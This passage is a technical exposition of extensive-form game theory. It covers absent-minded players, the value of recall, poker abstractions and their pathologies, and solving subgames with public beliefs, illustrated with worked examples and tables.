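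Inflation then lets Alice know Bob's choice, and we can solve the game by working backwards. If Bob chose heads, Alice should choose heads after a 2, and either choice wins half the time after a 0 or a 1. The team therefore wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

To find such an order in general, Gimbert and colleagues list the player's actions on the path to each ending. They look for an information set that contributes an action to every list and move it to the front. They then remove its action from each list and repeat the procedure, handling groups of lists separately if they share no information sets. In the example, Bob's information set appears in every list, while each of Alice's appears in only half of them. If several information sets qualify, any will do, so the procedure never backtracks and is fast.

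Reordering is not always enough. Suppose Bob sees Alice's choice but not the die. He has two information sets, one for each of Alice's choices, and no information set appears in every list. The team in the signalling game has the same structure. We can still make Bob decide in advance how he would answer heads and how he would answer tails. Each original ending then becomes two, one for each answer Bob could have planned for the choice Alice didn't make. The probabilities of these two endings add up to the original probability, so giving both endings the original payoff leaves the expected payoff unchanged.

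Gimbert and colleagues prove that this approach gives an equivalent game with A-loss recall whenever there is no absent-mindedness. They also construct trees with about n² endings for which the smallest such game has on the order of 2ⁿ endings. Some exponential growth was expected, because if a small equivalent game could always be found quickly, an NP-hard problem could be solved quickly too.

### What an absent-minded player can change

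The belief game and the reordering method both exclude absent-mindedness, where a path passes through the same information set more than once. Tewolde and colleagues study equilibria in games that allow it. Because Nash equilibria in behaviour strategies are hard to find and may not exist, they also consider weaker conditions, under which a player at one information set takes the plan for all other information sets as given.

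This condition has two versions when a player is absent-minded. Under evidential decision theory, a player who changes an action expects to make the same change at every visit to that information set, whereas under causal decision theory the change affects only the current visit. Aumann and colleagues' answer to the absent-minded driver problem follows the causal version.

In Tewolde and colleagues' version of that problem, the driver earns 6 by continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. Continuing with probability c at each junction gives an expected payoff of 6c²(1 − c), which peaks at 8/9 when c = 2/3. If the driver plans to exit at every junction, changing only the current move leads to an exit at the next one, which still earns nothing, so the plan is a causal equilibrium. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because continuing with probability 1/2 at every junction would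 earn 3/4 on average.

Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Evidential and causal equilibria are the same if there is no absent-mindedness. In the shoot-out, both players can make every choice with probability 1/2 and satisfy both the evidential and causal conditions. If one of the shooter's choices is random, changing the other makes no difference. These conditions are weak because they allow the shooter to earn 1/4 when changing both choices together could earn 1/2.

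A causal equilibrium always exists, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved in 2019. An evidential equilibrium may not exist if there are several players and one of them is absent-minded. The computational results, which are for close approximations, follow the same pattern:

| | Nash equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium | Causal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | NP-complete to decide whether a target payoff is possible | PLS-complete to find | CLS-complete to find |
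| Several players | Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether one exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether one exists | PPAD-complete to find |

PLS consists of problems that repeated local improvement can solve, though perhaps only after very many steps. CLS is the overlap of PLS and PPAD. The PLS result assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Finding a causal equilibrium with several forgetful players is therefore about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Although a causal equilibrium is relatively easy to find, it may be very poor.

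### What memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player would gain from perfect recall. They define the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it, for a chosen solution concept. A player with perfect recall remembers their own past information sets and actions, but learns nothing else. In one example, the player's expected payoff is 2/3 without perfect recall, 3/2 with it, and 2 if they also learn the outcome of a chance move they had never observed.

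Memory never hurts a single player who plays optimally. It doesn't help in games without chance moves or absent-mindedness, because the player can choose a path in advance and follow it. Berker and colleagues bound how much chance moves and absent-mindedness each contribute to the value of memory.

For absent-mindedness, the bound depends on the highest probability with which a player can follow a given path without remembering earlier visits. In the driver problem from the section on Kuhn's theorem, the path to the best exit has one "continue" and one "exit", so the driver can follow it with probability at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Memory can therefore multiply the driver's payoff by at most 4. The actual factor is 3, since memory raises the payoff from 4/3 to 4. The factor can be much larger in other games, such as 2ⁿ when a player must go left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to earn anything.

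Chance moves matter because a player can forget their outcomes. Suppose a player sees one of n equally likely outcomes and must name it twice, but forgets it before the second time. The player succeeds with probability 1/n, but would always succeed if they remembered the outcome. If a game has both chance moves and absent-mindedness, the product of the two bounds applies.

Under the weaker equilibrium concepts, memory can appear to harm even a single player. Additional information sets can make a bad plan an equilibrium. In such a plan, the player avoids a good path only because they intend to play badly later on it, and no change at a single information set improves the plan. Berker and colleagues exclude such plans with a refinement they call EDT-Nash equilibrium, which requires the plan to be equivalent to a limit of strategies that use every action and are almost optimal at each information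 set. With perfect recall, the EDT-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, but a partial improvement in memory can still add a worse EDT-Nash equilibrium.

With two players, better memory can hurt both of them more substantially. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble with her money. If she does, Bobble first runs in a free trial and then gets access to the money. It can cooperate or defect at each stage, but cannot remember whether the trial is over. Defecting during the trial ends the game.

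Payoffs such as the following produce the effect. Alice gets 1 and Bobble gets 0 if Alice walks away or Bobble defects during the trial. Both get 5 if Bobble cooperates twice. If Bobble cooperates in the trial and then defects, it gets 8 and Alice gets 0. A forgetful Bobble that defects with probability q at each stage expects

(1 − q)(5(1 − q) + 8q) = 5 − 2q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 0. Bobble therefore always cooperates, and Alice trusts it. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate during the trial and then take the money. Alice would expect this and walk away, so her payoff would fall from 5 to 1 and Bobble's from 5 to 0. Bobble would not need to be forgetful if it could make a binding promise to cooperate.

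## How far can the information in a game be simplified?

A game can be too large to solve even if no player forgets anything. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) put the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em at about 10¹⁸ states, when the best methods of the time could solve games with about 10¹². Researchers therefore solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, in which players ignore some of their information or have fewer actions, and then use its strategies in the original game. Unlike the sequence form, which describes the same strategies more compactly, an abstraction removes strategies, so it can change the equilibria.

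### Cards that make no difference

Leduc Hold'em, a small test game, has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over a community card, and a second round of betting follows. If nobody folds, a player whose card matches the community card wins. If neither player's card matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

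Suits play no part in these rules, so a player should lose nothing by treating the red jack and the black jack as the same card. Gilpin and Sandholm give a general condition for such mergers in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*. Two signals that could occur at the same point are interchangeable if we can pair everything that might be revealed after one with everything that might be revealed after the other, so that paired continuations are equally likely and lead to the same payoffs after any sequence of bets. In Leduc, we pair "player 1 has the red jack and player 2 the black one" with the reverse, and otherwise change only the colour of player 1's jack. Merging colours for all three ranks reduces the 120 possible deals of two private cards and a community card to 24.

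Gilpin and Sandholm prove that any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game, formed by merging signals, easily converts into an equilibrium of the original game by having each player treat merged signals alike. The theorem covers games with any number of players, provided that everyone sees all actions and the signals have an order, as poker hands do.

In Leduc, we can prove this using Kuhn's theorem. Suppose the players are in equilibrium in the smaller game, but player 1 could gain in the original by playing the two jacks differently. Swapping the jacks in player 1's new plan gives a second plan with the same payoff, because the swap affects neither the odds nor player 2's behaviour. Choosing between the two plans by a fair coin toss also earns that payoff. By Kuhn's theorem, this mixed strategy is equivalent to a behaviour strategy, which treats the jacks alike because the two plans are mirror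 images. Player 1 could therefore make the same gain in the smaller game, which contradicts the assumption that the players are in equilibrium there.

The original game may also have equilibria in which players treat the jacks differently. The merger deletes every plan that depends on a card's colour, so unlike Thompson's changes to a tree, it does not preserve the reduced normal form.

The GameShrink algorithm applies the condition repeatedly until no more signals can be merged. Its best-known success came in the 2000s with Rhode Island Hold'em, in which each player gets one card from a full deck and two community cards follow, with betting after each deal. Merging combinations that differ only by a swap of suits reduces the combinations of a private card and a first community card from 2,652 to 325, because all that matters is the two ranks and whether the suits match. The game tree has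 3.1 billion nodes, and its linear program has about 91 million rows. GameShrink reduced the program to about 1.2 million rows, which was small enough to solve exactly.

Larger games need further simplification. In Texas hold'em, merging starting hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits reduces their number from 1,326 to 169, but the game is still far too large to solve with a linear program.

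### Merging at a price

Few signals are exactly interchangeable, but many are nearly so. To bound the cost of merging them, we can compare the original game with an adjusted one in which the merger would be lossless. Suppose the adjustment changes no payoff by more than ε and moves a total probability of at most δ from some deals to others, and let D be the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. If the players use an equilibrium of the merged game in the original, no player can gain more than

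2(ε + δD)

by deviating. For any combination of strategies, the expected payoffs in the two games differ by at most ε + δD. A player who could gain more than twice that amount in the original game could therefore also gain in the adjusted one, where the strategies are an equilibrium.

For example, if the red jack earned 0.02 chips more than the black jack whenever it won, we could make the payoffs equal by adjusting each by 0.01. Nobody could then gain more than 0.02 chips by taking the colour into account.

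The bound is much less useful for a coarser merger. Suppose Leduc players cannot tell jacks from queens, but see whether the community card is a king and whether it matches their own. Swapping the two ranks changes who wins only when one player has a jack, the other has a queen and the community card is a king. With fixed bets of two chips in the first round and four in the second, and at most two bets per round, each player can put in up to 13 chips. We must then replace a win of 13 and a loss of 13 with the same number, so ε is 13 and the bound is 26 chips, but no deviation could gain more than that anyway.

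We can tighten the bound by averaging the error over all deals. The troublesome deals come up 2 times in 15, so the average error is at most 26/15, or about 1.7 chips, and the bound falls to about 3.5. For an even coarser merger, Waugh and colleagues found that the resulting strategy for player 1 could lose only about 0.54 chips per hand more than an optimal one. Such bounds are valid but often too loose to guide the choice of an abstraction.

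### Abstractions that forget

Abstractions can also save space by letting players forget, as Carminati and colleagues note. Suppose a poker player sorts hands into 10 groups in each of four betting rounds. With perfect recall, the player must distinguish up to 10,000 sequences of groups by the last round. A player who forgets the earlier groups must distinguish only 10 groups, or can sort the current hands into 10,000 finer groups in the same space.

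The bound above does not cover such abstractions because its proof assumes we have found an equilibrium of the merged game. With imperfect recall, the merged game may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, and the usual learning methods can fail even when there is no opponent.

Suppose a player goes left or right, forgets which, and chooses again, earning 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. Always going left earns 1. But counterfactual regret minimisation does not weight nodes by the player's own probability of reaching them. At the second move, going left therefore scores 1 at the node after left and 0 at the node after right, for a total of 1. Going right also totals 1, so the two actions score the same whatever the learner at the first move does. If the learners at both moves start with equal probabilities, neither ever changes, and the player earns only 1/2 on average.

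The method fails because the merged information set adds together two regrets of opposite sign. Forgetting is safe if the regrets at the merged information sets always have the same sign and a fixed ratio, because a small total then means that each one is small. This holds if we can pair the endings after one information set with those after the other so that:

- the player's later moves are the same in both, and so are all the moves of the opponents, as the opponents see them;
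- the player's payoffs have a fixed positive ratio;
- the probabilities of the chance moves also have a fixed ratio.

For example, a player who has rolled a 2 and then a 5 can safely forget the order if only the sum of the rolls matters and opponents have seen neither roll. In the forgotten-move example, the payoffs violate the second condition because going left earns 1 at one node and 0 at the other. When the ratios hold only approximately, regret is still bounded, but the bound includes an error that grows with the mismatch. In tests on die-roll poker, phantom tic-tac-toe and the dice game Bluff, this kind of forgetting saved a lot of memory and increased regret only slightly.

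Forgetting everything about earlier rounds can discard useful information. In recent comparisons on Texas hold'em, groupings that considered how a hand had developed outperformed a leading method that ignored this history, when both used the same number of groups.

### When more detail makes a strategy worse

Waugh and colleagues tested whether a finer abstraction, which resembles the original game more closely, gives a better strategy. They used Leduc, which is small enough to measure a strategy's quality exactly. Their measure is exploitability, the amount by which a strategy's worst-case result falls short of the value of the game. They report it in thousandths of a two-chip bet per hand, so the one-chip ante equals 500.

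They solved abstract games in which the two players could have different views of the cards. In the "two groups" view, a player cannot tell a jack from a queen. In the "three ranks" view, the player knows the rank of their private card. In both, the player learns only whether the community card matches their own. The table gives the exploitability of player 1's strategy:

| Player 1's view | Opponent has two groups | Opponent has three ranks | Opponent sees everything |
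|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| Three ranks | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Everything | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0.0 |

Moving both players from two groups to three ranks raises exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Giving player 1 complete information against an opponent who sees three ranks raises it to 491.0, or nearly an ante per hand.

An abstract game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have found an unusually exploitable one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium strategy in each game. With three ranks for both players, that strategy still had an exploitability of 357.7, so the choice of equilibrium made almost no difference there. It mattered a great deal in some other abstractions. When player 1 saw everything and the opponent could not tell a queen from a king, choosing the least exploitable equilibrium lowered exploitability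 from 345.7 to 232.9.

Leaving out bets caused similar problems. In a no-limit version of Leduc, player 1's strategy had an exploitability of 238.0 thousandths of a chip when the only permitted bet was all of a player's chips. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised this to 373.3, and adding two more sizes lowered it to 94.0.

A small zero-sum game from the same paper shows the cause. The numbers are payoffs to the row player:

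| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability of B. The row player's expected payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. Abstractions that leave out some of the columns give the following results:

| Columns in the abstraction | Equilibrium p | Value of the abstract game | Guaranteed payoff in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
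| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Adding column c makes B less attractive, so the row player uses it less often. But B protects the row player against d, which is still missing from the abstraction. The new strategy therefore guarantees less in the full game than any equilibrium strategy of the coarser abstraction.

Giving the row player more options can also weaken what its strategy guarantees in the full game. If the row player has only B and the column player only c, the row player must play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If we add A, the row player switches to A, which earns 8 against c but guarantees nothing in the full game. In Leduc, a player with full information similarly learns to exploit mistakes that only an abstracted opponent would make.

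Refining player 1's view cannot lower player 1's guaranteed payoff if the opponent's side is not abstracted, as in the last column of the Leduc table. An equilibrium strategy then maximises player 1's guaranteed payoff against every strategy the opponent has in the full game, and refinement gives player 1 more strategies to choose from. But this requires representing the opponent's side in full, which Waugh and colleagues considered infeasible for the poker games of the time.

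These results don't make coarse abstractions preferable in general. Exploitability was highest, at 755.8, when both players had the coarsest abstraction, in which they could not distinguish their private cards until the community card appeared. In the early computer poker competitions, the program using the largest abstract game had usually won. The results are also consistent with the error bound, because a finer abstraction may have a smaller bound while its actual loss rises, as long as the loss stays below that bound.

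### Why part of a game cannot be solved alone

A player could solve each part of a game in full detail when play reaches it, instead of simplifying the whole game in advance. Chess programs do this, because in a game with perfect information the best continuation depends only on the current position. Brown and Sandholm explain that with hidden information, the best continuation can depend on parts of the game that play has not reached.

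In their coin-toss example, only player 1 sees whether a fair coin has landed heads or tails. Player 1 can sell the coin for 0.5 after heads or −0.5 after tails, or keep it and let player 2 guess the side. If player 1 keeps it, player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads with probability 1/4, which makes keeping the coin worth 0.5 after heads and −0.5 after tails, the same as selling it.

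If we swap the two selling prices, player 2 should guess heads with probability 3/4. Player 2 never moves after a sale, but the prices still determine the right guess because they affect which coins player 1 keeps.

A public state consists of everything that all players have observed and know that the others have observed. To analyse play from a public state, we also need the probability of each combination of private information, which depends on how the players have been choosing their actions. A public belief state is this probability distribution.

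In Kuhn poker, suppose everyone knows that player 1 always bets a king, bets a jack one time in three, and never bets a queen. Player 1's first action then changes the probabilities of the six deals as follows:

| Player 1's card, player 2's card | Before the action | After a check | After a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Jack, king | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Queen, jack | 1/6 | 3/10 | 0 |
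| Queen, king | 1/6 | 3/10 | 0 |
| King, jack | 1/6 | 0 | 3/8 |
| King, queen | 1/6 | 0 | 3/8 |

We can turn this into a game without hidden information by making players announce how they will play. Before acting, player 1 publicly states a probability of betting for each card. A referee then chooses the action at random, using the probability stated for the card player 1 actually has. Everyone sees the action and updates the probabilities of player 1's possible cards in the same way. Each position in the new game is a belief that all players share, and each move is a rule for choosing an action based on the card.

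### Announcements within a team

This conversion works perfectly for players with a common goal. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) attributes this result to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013).

In one example, two players each pick a side of a coin and win 1 if they match. The second player does not see the first player's choice. If the first picks heads with probability p, the second can win with probability max(p, 1 − p). The value of the second player's position therefore depends on p, which makes it impossible to solve the game by working backwards from the end (backward induction). If the first player announces a prescription, such as "heads", the second knows that heads is worth 1 and tails 0, and backward induction works again.

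As in the belief game for teams, the players can agree on their prescriptions beforehand, so they don't need to communicate during play. They also don't need to randomise, because some pure plan is optimal. The resulting problem has a single decision-maker and no hidden state. Its beliefs include probabilities, whereas the belief game's are only sets of nodes.

### The right value but the wrong strategy

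In a zero-sum game, announcements give the correct value but may give a bad strategy. Sokota and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors, taken from Brown and colleagues' work in 2020, in which the stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. The payoffs to the first player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
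| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and every action earns 0 on average.

Now suppose the first player must announce these probabilities before the second player chooses. Any other announcement would let the second player win on average, so the first player should announce 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The value of the game remains 0, because in a zero-sum game a player who uses an equilibrium strategy loses nothing by revealing it.

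But the second player is now indifferent among all three actions. "Always scissors" is a best reply to the announcement, so it is part of an equilibrium of the game with announcements. In the original game, the first player could answer it with rock, and the second player would lose 2 every time, the most anyone can lose in this game. Sokota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the belief game can correspond to strategies that are as exploitable as possible.

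The second player can safely play "always scissors" only because of the announcement. If the first player switched to rock to exploit this, the second player would hear about the switch in advance and respond with paper. In the original game, the second player gets no such warning.

The same thing happens in Kuhn poker. In the belief state after a bet, player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding with a queen, so a solver that uses only this belief state may have player 2 always fold the queen. If player 2 does this and otherwise follows the equilibrium plan from the section on computation, player 1 can bet every jack, while still betting every king and checking every queen. This changes player 1's average result from a loss of 1/18 per hand to a gain of 1/18.

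Teams avoid the problem because their members have no reason to exploit each other.

### Three repairs

Several poker programs of the 2010s used what Sokota and colleagues call opt-out values. When solving one part of the game, the program lets the opponent choose, for each possible piece of private information, between playing on and taking a fixed payoff. This payoff represents what the opponent could have earned by avoiding that part of the game. In the coin-toss example, the payoffs are the selling prices, and guessing heads with probability 1/4 becomes the only solution. But the program must estimate these values separately, and a small error in them can change the strategy suddenly.

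Brown and colleagues' ReBeL (2020) instead used a learning method that guarantees low regret. But after searching part of the game, ReBeL must follow the strategy it found until that part ends. It must also use the same number of search steps in play as in training, and a small change in the belief can cause a large change in its strategy.

Sokota and colleagues remove the second player's indifference by changing the payoffs. They penalize each player for departing from a reference strategy, such as choosing all actions with equal probability. The penalty is a small number α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the player's strategy differs from the reference strategy. With this penalty, every subgame has a unique equilibrium if the reference strategy gives every action positive probability.

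Uniqueness is enough to make the equilibria of the two games match. The first announcement in an equilibrium of the belief game must match the first decision rule of an equilibrium of the original game. The original game has only one equilibrium, and its continuation is the only equilibrium of the subgame that follows. A player who solves that subgame must therefore find the same continuation, and the same argument applies to every later move.

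In the rock-paper-scissors example, with α = 0.01 and equal probabilities as the reference, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.401, 0.399 and 0.200. After this announcement, rock is worth only 0.007 more to the second player than scissors, but the penalty is so small that this difference makes the second player choose rock about twice as often as scissors.

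The changed payoffs introduce some error. If a game lasts T moves and the reference strategy gives every action a probability of at least ε, the strategy's exploitability is at most

αT |log ε|.

In the example, this bound is 0.01 × 2 × log 3, or about 0.022. The actual figure is about 0.0014, compared with 2 for "always scissors". Making α smaller brings the strategy as close to an equilibrium as we like.

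Sokota and colleagues tested the theory on this game and on Kuhn poker. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, the learning method approached an equilibrium of the belief game, but the second player's strategy stayed highly exploitable in the original game. With a fixed penalty, exploitability settled at a low positive level, and with a gradually shrinking penalty it went to zero.

These tests used tiny games, and the paper leaves a comparison with ReBeL on larger ones to future work. A very small penalty may make the equilibrium hard to compute when a neural network approximates it, although other experiments suggest that fairly large penalties can work well enough in practice. The method also applies to games between two opposing teams, because a team game converts into a two-player game with perfect recall. It does not extend directly to games that are not zero-sum.

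Public beliefs remove the hidden information, but even with a perfect repair they replace a finite set of positions with a continuous range of probabilities. In two-player Texas hold'em, storing a belief takes up to 1,326 numbers per player, one for each possible hand. This is manageable because, as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem, the probability of each history is a product of one factor for chance and one for each player. In games with much more private information, computing the beliefs can be hard in itself. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, researchers had to use complicated approximations.
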